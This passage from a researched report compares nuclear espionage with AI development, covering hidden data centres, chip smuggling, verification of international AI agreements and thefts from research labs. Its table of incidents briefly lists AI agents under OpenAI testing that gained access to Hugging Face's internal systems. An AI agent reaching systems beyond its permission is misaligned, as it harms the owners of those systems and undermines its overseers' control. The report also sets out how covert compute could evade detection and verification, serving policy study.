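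Decoding the messages and identifying the spies took years. In December 1946 Meredith Gardner, the codebreaking project's main translator, read a two-year-old message that listed leading Manhattan Project scientists. The messages used cover names for agents, so the FBI had to match details in the text with real people. A memo by AFSA (1950), the codebreaking agency of the time, dates the identification of Fuchs to August 1949, the month of the first Soviet test. He confessed in January 1950. His information led the FBI to the courier, Harry Gold, who led them to Greenglass that June, and Greenglass implicated his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg.

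Hall used a different courier and admitted nothing. According to OSTI's *The Venona Intercepts*, the government had too little evidence against him without Venona, which it would not reveal in open court. He stayed free, and the public learned of his spying only when the government released the messages in 1995.

Moscow found out about Venona well before the public did. Bill Weisband, a KGB agent, worked among the American codebreakers from 1945, and the British official Kim Philby regularly received summaries from 1949, but neither could take back the old telegrams the Americans already held. The Extropians' plan to coordinate an AI project through encrypted messages carries the same risk, because an eavesdropper can store the messages for years until somebody finds a mistake in the encryption.

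### Why nobody stopped them

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* attributes the Manhattan Project's security failures to divided responsibility, a shortage of scientists and the priorities of the project's leaders. The FBI and army intelligence both worked to detect spies, but they disliked each other. Army officers vetted the project's staff until the FBI took over in 1947.

The division did not always prevent detection. Officers thwarted Soviet approaches to physicists at Berkeley, and in 1944 had several suspected employees dismissed from the project's Chicago laboratory. Klehr and Haynes, in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, describe how both agencies identified the chemist Clarence Hiskey as a spy and watched his Soviet controller. In that case the agencies had a Soviet officer to follow, whereas Fuchs dealt with Gold, an inconspicuous chemist who could meet both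 scientists and Soviet officials without attracting attention.

The shortage of scientists was harder to fix. American physicists thought the bomb would have taken significantly longer without their British and Canadian colleagues. Britain vouched for Fuchs, and the army accepted its word without asking what it was based on. British officials knew that Gestapo reports had named him as a Communist, but they had no way to check the claim. The shortage also affected the choice of Los Alamos's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer. Army security officers objected to his Communist friends and relatives, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the whole project, ordered them to clear him because he thought Oppenheimer was essential.

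Groves also worried about Congress. He feared that politicians would cut off the project's huge budget if they heard about it, or investigate its leaders after the war. He later told Congress that his security staff had focused on leaks and indiscretions more than on disloyalty. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy gives a kinder explanation. The project had to stay secret from Germany and Japan, so officers needed to keep every employee quiet, however little they knew. The committee estimated that around 200,000 people had taken part in the three countries, and that only a few hundred could have given Moscow very important information. In both accounts, officers spread their effort over a huge workforce, although a small group mattered far more.

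OSTI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could have prevented the spying, given how many Americans sympathised with communism. But ordinary background checks might have flagged Greenglass, who had joined the Young Communist League at 16, and Hall, who had been a labour organiser at college. A rule strict enough to exclude both men, though, would also have excluded many loyal people, including Oppenheimer. Monitoring behaviour at work would have been little use against Fuchs, who was known for obeying security rules scrupulously.

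### How much time did Moscow save?

Soon after Fuchs's arrest, American officials began estimating how much time spying had saved the Soviet bomb programme. Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, thought Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the November 1950 news report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Joint Committee credited four spies with saving at least 18 months, and the Energy Department's later history gives a figure of at least 12 to 18 months. William Laurence of the New York Times put the saving at three years or more, and possibly ten. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence, which implies a saving of two or three years. The historian Michael Gordin thinks it is an open question whether the spies saved any time at all.

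These people were not all measuring the same thing. Dean was talking about Fuchs alone. The Joint Committee's estimate also covered Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, though the committee admitted that it did not know whether he had spied before then. It left out Hall, whose spying was still secret. To reach its figure, the committee asked how much further ahead the American project would have been if it had started with the information Moscow held by the end of 1945. But the Soviet project had little uranium, so it could not have used that information as quickly.

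Published information also helped the Soviet project. Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government released the Smyth Report, an official account of how the Manhattan Project had worked. Groves hoped that a single authorised account would limit disclosures by journalists and former employees. Soviet managers used the report to train engineers and as a checklist of problems to solve. They then filled some of its deliberate gaps with stolen documents, so nobody can neatly separate what the report contributed from what espionage did.

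Gordin is doubtful because Soviet scientists did not trust the stolen material, so they checked and repeated the work. Secrecy added to the repetition, because Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, could not tell most of his colleagues that he was reading American documents. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), drawing on Holloway's research, he dropped hints in seminars and proposed promising lines of work, which others then investigated for themselves. Some colleagues credited him with remarkable intuition. Gordin accepts that the spies "surely saved much uncertainty" even if they saved no time. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* replies, reasonably, that checking a design is usually easier than inventing one.

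A shortage of uranium and plutonium probably delayed the Soviet bomb more than a lack of ideas did. In August 1945 Soviet officials did not know where they would get enough uranium. Holloway says in the museum interview that a Soviet team found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, which Kurchatov thought had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. That one stock may have saved as much time as the whole spy ring did by the lowest estimates, although the two savings cannot simply be added together. Soviet engineers later had to shut down their first plutonium production reactor for a year, and they had no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

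The espionage still helped. The stolen work on plutonium gave the Soviet Union a detailed route to a bomb when highly enriched uranium was especially hard for it to make. A saving of one to three years seems plausible, but every figure is an informed guess.

Even if spying saved the Soviet bomb project only a little time, the effects could have been large. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that Stalin agreed to support North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 partly because he expected his new bomb to deter the United States. Without the spies, that war might have come later or not at all. This is possible but hard to test, because the Communist victory in China and the withdrawal of American troops from South Korea had also changed Stalin's position by then.

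### Khan and the centrifuge designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge technology, which was closer to the bottleneck. In 1972 he joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco, a consortium formed by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to enrich uranium for power stations. Its centrifuges spun uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier atoms drifted outwards.

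In the autumn of 1974, a few months after India's first nuclear test, Khan spent 16 days at the Urenco plant in Almelo translating documents about an advanced German centrifuge. He had already written to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering to help. When he left for Pakistan in December 1975, he had designs for more than one type of centrifuge and knew which firms supplied the parts. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes his motive as nationalism.

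Khan's colleague Frits Veerman reported his suspicions about him, and in 1975 Khan's employer moved him away from centrifuge work. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that Dutch officials had considered arresting Khan but the CIA had asked them to let him go so it could monitor him. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information by letter, but an appeal court overturned the verdict two years later because he had not properly received the summons.

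Khan's laboratory in Pakistan enriched its first small quantity of uranium in April 1978, a little over two years after he left the Netherlands. It was producing weapons-grade uranium by the first half of the 1980s. Dutch and German engineers had been developing centrifuges since the 1950s, so Pakistan probably skipped a decade or more of work. Pakistan also bought what it couldn't make, including thousands of special steel tubes from a Dutch company, so the list of suppliers may have been as valuable as the centrifuge drawings.

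Khan and his associates later sold the technology abroad, which makes it possible to compare what different buyers did with much the same designs.

| Country | Designs arrived | What came with them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 1974 to 1975 | Khan himself and his knowledge of suppliers | First enrichment in 1978 |
| Iran | From 1987 | Drawings, parts and some advice | Small tests from 1999, enrichment for reactor fuel announced in 2006 |
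| Libya | From 1997 | Complete machines, parts and later a bomb design | No enrichment before Libya gave up the programme in 2003 |

Libya had money but few engineers. Its officials told inspectors that nobody in the country was competent to evaluate the bomb design it had bought. Iran's slower progress is harder to interpret, since its government moved cautiously and suspended much of the work for a time under diplomatic pressure. Still, the contrast with Pakistan suggests that Pakistan gained a great deal from having the thief run the project, where he could explain what he had taken.

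### Why a design is not enough

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons depend on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain by practice and that documents do not convey. They interviewed American bomb designers, who said newcomers needed years of apprenticeship before they could judge whether a change to a tested design was safe to make. Equations and computer programs helped, but designers also had to know when to distrust them. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the world would partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons. Anyone who wanted them again would have to rediscover much of the craft, even if they had the old drawings.

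As evidence, they noted that the Soviet Union took four years after Hiroshima to test a bomb based on a stolen design, while the Americans had needed about three from the start of their project. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs, but did not test a bomb until 1952. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because both countries also had to build reactors and find money after an exhausting war. The delays could therefore have come from a lack of plutonium rather than a lack of skill.

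An American experiment in the 1960s also suggests that design is not the hardest part of building a nuclear weapon. The Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb using only public information. After about three years, they had an implosion design that the laboratory's experts thought would work. They did not have to make the plutonium or machine the parts, so the experiment did not test the practical skills that Libya lacked.

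The case that tacit knowledge matters is stronger in biology, where living material varies from batch to batch. In her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley examined several programmes, including the Soviet one. Staff at a factory in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, needed several years to produce an anthrax weapon that Soviet military scientists had already developed, even though they had written procedures and help from experienced specialists. She also found that secrecy slowed such programmes, because scientists who cannot discuss their work have trouble learning from one another's failures. Kurchatov's hints in seminars are a milder example of secrecy hindering learning.

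### What carries over to AI

AI researchers rely on tacit knowledge too. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives the example of "taste", the ability to tell which research problems are worth pursuing. Students learn it slowly by watching a supervisor react to their ideas. Engineers who train large models learn from experience why a run is failing and which measurements to believe. A thief who copied their notes would miss some of this knowledge.

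Tacit knowledge protects AI projects less than it protected bomb projects, though. Much of an AI engineer's skill ends up in working code, which a thief can run and study, and a mistake in a training run usually wastes time and computing power but doesn't poison anyone. People can also take tacit knowledge to a rival by changing jobs. When Soviet agents such as Seborer moved to the Soviet Union, officials there did not trust them enough to make full use of them. An AI company can openly hire a competitor's engineers and put them straight to work.

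*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* also argues that spying will matter less if the "scaling hypothesis" is right. Under this hypothesis, existing methods will produce extremely capable AI once developers apply enough computing power, so no single idea is worth much to a thief. This reasoning holds for stolen ideas but not for the finished model, because a thief who copies the model weights gets the product of all that computing power without paying for it.

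A thief can also use a model's weights without the skill needed to train it. In March 2023 somebody leaked the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had offered only to approved researchers. Within about two weeks hobbyists were running versions of it on laptops, though few of them could have trained such a model themselves.

A thief still needs chips to run the model, and the largest models need a lot of them. Training a better model also takes tacit knowledge that the thief doesn't get from the stolen copy, and meanwhile the original developer moves ahead. A country that stole weights once might catch up briefly and then fall behind again, unless it kept stealing or used the time to train its own engineers. The exception would be a stolen model good enough to do AI research itself, because it would supply some of the missing skill.

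Theft would likewise help more with some parts of uploading than others. Preserving and scanning a brain would probably depend on practical skill, more like growing anthrax than running software, and a rival who stole the procedures could spend years learning to follow them. But anyone who copied a finished upload of a physicist would also get the physicist's tacit knowledge, if the copy was willing to help.

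## Could a large AI project or uploading laboratory be hidden today?

The companies that build the largest AI models barely try to hide their buildings. They announce many in press releases, apply for permits and buy electricity from ordinary utilities. A secret project of the same size would need the same land, power and chips, so the open projects are a good guide to what it would have to hide.

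### The largest sites

AI companies train their models in data centres, buildings full of computers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest AI site the research group was tracking in November 2026. Its computers can draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW), more than the roughly 800 MW that the city of San Diego uses on average. Colossus 2 came next with 946 MW, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. Epoch expects a site Microsoft is building in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 MW in 2028. It calculates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

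Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its researchers work entirely from open sources. They find candidate sites through news, company announcements and social media, then study satellite images, permits and company disclosures. If they know which chips a site uses and how many, they estimate its power by multiplying the number of chips by the power each one needs. Otherwise they estimate it from the cooling equipment visible on the roof or beside the building. They think their figure is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. The cooling model on its own is less precise, and Epoch warns in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that a site's real cooling capacity may be twice or half the model's estimate.

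Outsiders have plenty of time to notice a large data center during construction. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in a little under two years. One clear satellite picture a month would produce about twenty pictures of the work in that time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such pictures as an independent check because permits and company statements are unreliable on their own.

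Even so, Epoch estimated in *Largest AI Data Center* that its public database covered only 26% of global AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026. Most of the rest is probably not secret, since Epoch concentrates on sites that will reach about 100 MW, and smaller ones attract less news.

### From chips to megawatts

Researchers usually measure AI computing in H100-equivalents, after a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A standard server holds eight H100s and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts (kW), including its memory and fans. For 100,000 chips, that gives:

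100,000 × 10.2 kW ÷ 8 = 127,500 kW, or about 130 MW

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives the same figure. Epoch's standard allowances for cooling and other losses would raise the total to between 150 and 180 MW.

An aluminium smelter that produces 100,000 tonnes a year is a reasonable comparison. Each tonne takes about 14 megawatt-hours of electricity, so the smelter draws about 160 MW day and night. A grid operator would certainly know about a customer of that size, but might not question a believable explanation for the demand. A cryptocurrency mine would be a better disguise than a smelter because, like an AI data centre, it is a shed full of chips that run around the clock. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites official figures for 137 such mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275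 MW. The biggest can draw 500 MW.

A government might be able to power a covert site of this size without the public grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts.

A hidden data centre would still have to get rid of its heat, since computers turn almost all their electricity into heat. Removing 130 MW by evaporation alone would take about 4.6 million litres of water a day, nearly enough to fill two Olympic swimming pools. An underground site would have the same problem, though instruments that detect underground construction may not be able to tell a data centre from other underground structures. The sea could absorb the heat, and some people have proposed sinking the whole data centre. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) said it was unclear whether this would be feasible at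 the scale of frontier training, and that nobody had seriously studied how to detect such a site.

### How small must a site be to disappear?

Koopmanschap and Barten asked when detection would fail under an international agreement to limit AI. They compared sites of different sizes, mainly by the cooling equipment each would need. The table adds how long each site would take to do 10²⁴ training calculations, the limit in the strictest proposal they reviewed. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, took about a third as many. The times assume each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed.

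| H100-equivalents | Power for computing | Appearance from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 130 MW | A large site with its own cooling plant | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 to 13 MW | Cooling towers beside a fairly small building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | About 1.3 MW | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel | 1 month |
| 100 | About 0.13 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months |

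A site with 10,000 chips stands out because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. The computers need only about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Common air-cooled units are enough for a site with 1,000 chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly detect sites above about 10 MW if nobody is trying to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. But the evidence for this boundary comes mainly from one small test. A program by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample of satellite images and missed all four smaller ones (0.5 to 3.2 MW). Four misses are too few to establish that small sites are invisible, because a method that found half of them would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap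 and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Deliberate concealment makes the estimate even less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They don't give a probability, and there is little public evidence to calculate one from.

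Electricity records narrow the search for large sites more than for small ones. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough that inspectors could plausibly check them one by one. Millions of ordinary businesses, however, use as much power as a 100-chip site.

Investigators can also combine methods. If three methods each had a 50% chance of finding a site, and their failures were independent, at least one would succeed 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). But a good disguise can defeat several methods at once. If a data centre were inside a working smelter, observers could attribute its power line, heat and lorry traffic to the smelting.

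People who work at a hidden project are a more independent source of information about it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) recommend protecting whistleblowers, inspecting suspicious sites and collecting records from companies that supply specialised data-centre parts. They expect whistleblowers and chip records to remain useful even if a developer spreads training over many small clusters, which would make satellite images and inspections less effective.

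### Following the chips

Chips may be easier to track than buildings because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all the advanced processors, ASML in the Netherlands makes the only machines that can print their finest patterns, and three firms make the high-speed memory. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them. They expect further tracing to leave about a million unaccounted for, and use this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

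That limit is not very reassuring, because a million H100s would draw about 1,300 MW, more than the New Carlisle site does. The untraced chips are probably scattered among many owners, but the accounts alone can't rule out a hidden cluster as large as any that exists today.

Chip smuggling is the best evidence that buyers can hide very large purchases. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

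Epoch's researchers started with indictments and news reports, which together alleged that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or gone missing. They then guessed what share of the smuggling had been detected, choosing a median of 25% and a range from 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The total depends heavily on this guess. Taking the allegations at face value, 300,000 detected chips would mean 375,000 in total if 80% were detected and 3 million if 10% were. The researchers discounted the allegations, because some may be false and some shipments may never have reached China. They also made a second estimate from the number of dealers in the Chinese grey market and their sales, and the two results overlapped.

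Some individual cases are large. Prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion through a front company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes a reported order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million and the arrest of three people in Singapore over servers worth $390 million.

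Smuggling also leaves traces in trade statistics. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. It might help an investigator choose which companies to examine, but it doesn't show where the chips are.

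These buyers only had to hide from the American government. Reselling restricted chips is legal in China, so a buyer there can install them in an ordinary data centre without worrying about the local police. A private group hiding from its own government would have a harder time.

The group would also have to hide its spending. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that a site with 199,000 H100-equivalents cost $9 billion, or about $45,000 each. At that price, 100,000 would cost $4.5 billion. A large state could put that in a secret budget, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project, but private founders would have to tell some of their investors what they were paying for.

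Staff movements are another clue. The forum post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* adapts banks' methods against money laundering and suggests combining job advertisements with customs data, building permits, and electricity and water use. Investigators could also check whether well-known researchers have suddenly stopped publishing, which is what Flyorov noticed in 1942. This would probably work less well now, because AI companies already keep much of their research to themselves.

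*AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates how much AI hardware China could hide if it and the United States agreed to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The group assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and that the United States enforces its own policies well. It estimates that China could then acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence. That would be 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, out of about 200 million in the world at the start of 2029 in the scenario. The estimate depends on the group's judgement, since nobody has yet tried to enforce such an agreement.

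### The same result from less hardware

Newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch projects that the Omaha site will grow from 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW to 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. At that projected efficiency, a 10 MW site, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, could hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents instead of about 8,000.

Better algorithms further reduce the computing power a project needs. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would, in a little over two years, need only 10,000 to get the same result in the same time. But the estimate is quite uncertain, and open projects would use the same improvements to move further ahead.

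A common objection to controlling AI by controlling hardware is that an efficient enough algorithm could produce superhuman AI on modest equipment. In a forum discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant argued that researchers would probably discover and publish such an algorithm. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power, which would make a small laboratory less likely to discover one. Both arguments are speculative, since nobody has found such an algorithm.

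Existing models show how much a fairly small site can do. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it used 2,048 chips for the final training run of its V3 model in 2024. At the power draw of ordinary H100 servers, these chips would use about 2.6 MW, well below the level at which Clymer's program failed. DeepSeek then used 512 chips, or about 0.7 MW, to turn V3 into R1, a model that works through problems step by step. These figures leave out earlier experiments, which may have needed much more.

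DeepSeek also published the weights of both models, as several other companies have done with theirs. A group can adapt such an open-weight model on a few servers, which would not look unusual from outside. This is close to the project Yudkowsky had in mind in 1999, except that another company has already paid for the hard part, training the original model.

The strictest proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison is meant to deal with this by monitoring any cluster at least as powerful as 16 H100s, which fit in two servers. At the speed assumed in the table, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the proposed limit of 10²⁴ calculations, so the threshold makes sense technically. But no satellite could find such a cluster, and inspectors would have to rely almost entirely on tracking chips from the factory onward.

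A small hidden project would still be at a great disadvantage. A 10 MW site has about a hundredth of the power available at New Carlisle, and its staff would have far less room for failed experiments. This disadvantage would probably stop them from overtaking the leading companies, but not from adapting a good published model for a dangerous purpose.

### Hiding what runs inside a known building

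A company can also hide its work in a publicly known building. The same chips can be used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or run somebody else's software. Epoch knows that Google owns the Omaha site, but lists Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, only as a speculative user. A large site may also run many jobs at once, so outsiders can't tell from its size how much of it goes to any single project.

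Training can leave physical clues. Thousands of chips may pause and restart together, which makes the site's power use swing. But operators have good reasons to smooth out those swings, and even a clear signal wouldn't show what the model was learning to do. Outsiders need an informant or the operator's cooperation to find that out.

Several research groups are working on systems that would let countries check each other's data centres without seeing one another's secrets. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think such checks could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. One of their schemes combines special monitoring hardware with a separate data centre that both sides have inspected and trust to run the tests.

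*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes how part of this might work. Devices on every cable in and out of the site compute a short fingerprint, called a hash, of all the data that passes. An auditor keeps the hashes and can later demand the original data. If the operator hands over different data, its hash won't match the one the auditor kept.

Auditors then have to check that the recorded work is what the operator claimed. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes rerunning a random sample of it. If 1% of the records were false and auditors checked 300 at random, they would find at least one false record with probability:

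1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This works only if the records cover everything the chips did. An operator might leave some of the work out of them, or send results out by slightly varying the timing of messages, so the proposal also includes physical monitoring and regular wiping of the computers' memory.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that the checks don't have to be perfect. A government that wants to cheat secretly has to consider what happens if it is caught. If *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the cost of being caught and *B* the benefit of cheating, then it should be deterred when:

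p × C > B

If the punishment for getting caught would be 20 times as large as the potential gain, a detection chance above 5% should be enough to deter a government from running a secret project. Making the punishment that large is difficult, because other governments must be willing to impose it, and a government that expects AI to give it decisive power may think the benefit is worth almost any punishment.

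All these systems apply to buildings inspectors already know about. Baker and colleagues also suggest comparing data centres with their design documents, as IAEA inspectors do with nuclear plants. This could reveal a hidden room full of chips inside a declared data centre, but not a second data centre somewhere else.

### What an uploading laboratory would need

Any estimate of the laboratory's size has to start from research on smaller brains and pieces of tissue. In the most developed approach, technicians preserve a brain with chemicals, cut it into slices about 40 millionths of a millimetre thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then lines up the images and traces every neuron and its connections, while people correct its mistakes. Researchers then write a program that calculates how signals travel through the network. They also need measurements of how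 the cells behave, because the images don't show everything that affects a signal.

Researchers have completed the first two steps for some very small brains. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a simplified simulation that could run on a laptop. The simulation correctly predicted how some of the fly's neurons respond to tastes, but it was far from an upload because it treated nearly all neurons as identical and could not learn.

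Mammal brains are much harder to map. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of about one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing some 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. Five electron microscopes took about six months to photograph it, or 2.5 years of work for a single microscope. The year before, a team from Harvard and Google published a map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex, and its images took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). The table scales these figures up to whole brains.

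| | One cubic millimetre | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume in cubic millimetres | 1 | About 500 | About 1.2 million |
| Years of work for one microscope | 2.5 | 1,250 | 3 million |
| Images in petabytes | 1.4 | 700 | 1.7 million |

A laboratory could scan a mouse brain in five years with 250 microscopes, which might fit in a warehouse. To scan a human brain in ten years, it would need 300,000. If each one took up ten square metres and drew 3 kW, they would cover three square kilometres and use 900 MW, nearly as much as Colossus 2.

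The cost is also far more than the billion dollars Merkle expected. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that a complete map of the mouse brain would cost about $10 billion, mostly to pay people to correct the software's tracing. At the same price per cubic millimetre, a human brain would cost roughly $24 trillion. Nobody would start at today's price, so the figure mainly shows how far the methods have to improve.

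The size of the computer needed to run the finished upload is much less clear. In their 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a simulation would take about 10¹⁸ calculations a second if a simple model of each neuron is enough, and 10²² if it has to reproduce the electrical activity along each cell's branches. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ a second. The simple version would therefore need about 1,000 chips and 1.3 MW, which is easy to hide. The detailed one would need ten million chips and 13,000 MW, more than twelve times the capacity of New Carlisle. Real simulations would probably need more chips, because moving data between them takes time.

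Cheaper scanning could make the laboratory much less conspicuous. In 2025 a team at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and Google described LICONN, a method that embeds brain tissue in a gel and swells it to about 16 times its original length. This makes the connections between neurons large enough to see with a light microscope, which many biology laboratories already own. The team tested the method on small samples. A whole human brain would swell to about five cubic metres, and a laboratory would still have to cut and photograph all of it. AI software that made fewer tracing mistakes would also help, because it would remove most of the cost of human checking.

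An uploading project would also have a good cover story, because medical researchers use the same microscopes and preserved tissue to study diseases such as Alzheimer's. A state could run the scanning stage openly as a brain-mapping programme and keep only its final purpose secret, much as Biopreparat used civilian institutes. Outsiders might know all of the project's sites and scientists without learning that its directors planned to run a copy of someone's mind.

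### Is AI now easier to see than uploading?

Yudkowsky's claim that "You can't hide the lab" still holds for anyone who tries to scan a human brain with today's methods, because the microscopes alone would need as much space as a small town. But he was comparing uploading with AI, and contrary to what he expected, AI projects are now much more visible than brain-mapping projects. The leading AI companies use as much electricity as cities, while the largest brain-mapping projects fit inside ordinary research institutes.

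That could change if somebody seriously tried to upload a human, or if AI developers learned to work with much less hardware. Small AI projects can already avoid most of the visible work by building on models that other people have released. An uploading project can't do this, because nobody has made an upload yet.

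## What have states and criminals taken from civilian research laboratories?

Companies whose data centres are too big to hide have to keep intruders away from the designs, code and models inside. Most of what the public knows about thefts from civilian laboratories comes from prosecutors, intelligence agencies and the victims. These sources report many thefts of documents and some of source code, but very few of AI models.

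| Target | Who got in | What they got | Time before discovery | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and other firms, 2009 | Hackers in China | Intellectual property, reportedly including source code | Probably months | Chinese government suspected, never proved in court |
| Vaccine researchers, 2020 | Russian, Chinese and North Korean hackers | Mostly undisclosed | Mostly undisclosed | States, according to Western agencies and Microsoft |
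| Google, 2022 to 2023 | Linwei Ding, an employee | Over 2,000 pages on chips and data centres | About 19 months | Ding himself, with no proven link to a government |
| OpenAI, 2023 | An unnamed hacker | Staff discussions of AI designs | Undisclosed | A private individual, OpenAI believed |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Members of an online forum | Use of a restricted model | Up to two weeks | Apparently curious individuals |
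| Hugging Face, 2026 | AI agents that OpenAI was testing | Access to internal systems | Days | Nobody intended it, according to OpenAI |

### Break-ins by foreign hackers

Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) disclosed, with unusual frankness for a victim, that hackers in China had stolen some of the company's intellectual property. Google said it had detected the attack in mid-December 2009 and that at least twenty other large companies, in industries including finance, media and chemicals, had faced similar attacks. The security firm McAfee named the campaign Operation Aurora.

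Google did not say exactly what it had lost. The New York Times later reported that the hackers had taken code for the system that manages users' passwords. Security researchers dated the start of the wider campaign to mid-2009, so the hackers may have had several months before Google noticed them.

The hackers also tried to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, who would interest a government more than a business rival. Even so, Villeneuve (2010), in *Google's New Approach*, considered the Chinese government's role unclear. A leaked American diplomatic cable later quoted a Chinese contact who blamed China's senior leaders, but the claim was second-hand, and China denied involvement.

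In July 2020, British, American and Canadian agencies warned that a hacking group called APT29 was attacking COVID-19 vaccine developers in all three countries. They thought the group was almost certainly part of Russian intelligence. They did not name the victims or say what the group had managed to steal. Russia denied involvement.

A few days later, American prosecutors charged two Chinese men, Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi, with hacking hundreds of organisations over ten years, partly for China's Ministry of State Security. They accused the men of stealing terabytes of data from other industries, but accused them only of looking for weaknesses in the networks of companies researching COVID-19. In November Microsoft reported that Russian and North Korean groups had attacked seven companies working on vaccines and treatments, and said its software had blocked most of the attacks.

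The clearest loss was at a regulator, the European Medicines Agency, which announced in December 2020 that hackers had accessed documents submitted for approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. Some of the documents appeared online in January, including emails, some of which the agency said had been altered in ways that could damage trust in vaccines. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, citing unnamed sources, blamed both Russian and Chinese spies. Better security at the companies could not have prevented the breach, because they had to give the regulator their data.

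### A Google engineer's start-up

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software for its AI data centres, so he had legitimate access to confidential designs. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he began copying files to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year. Within weeks of his first upload, a young Chinese company offered to make him its chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai.

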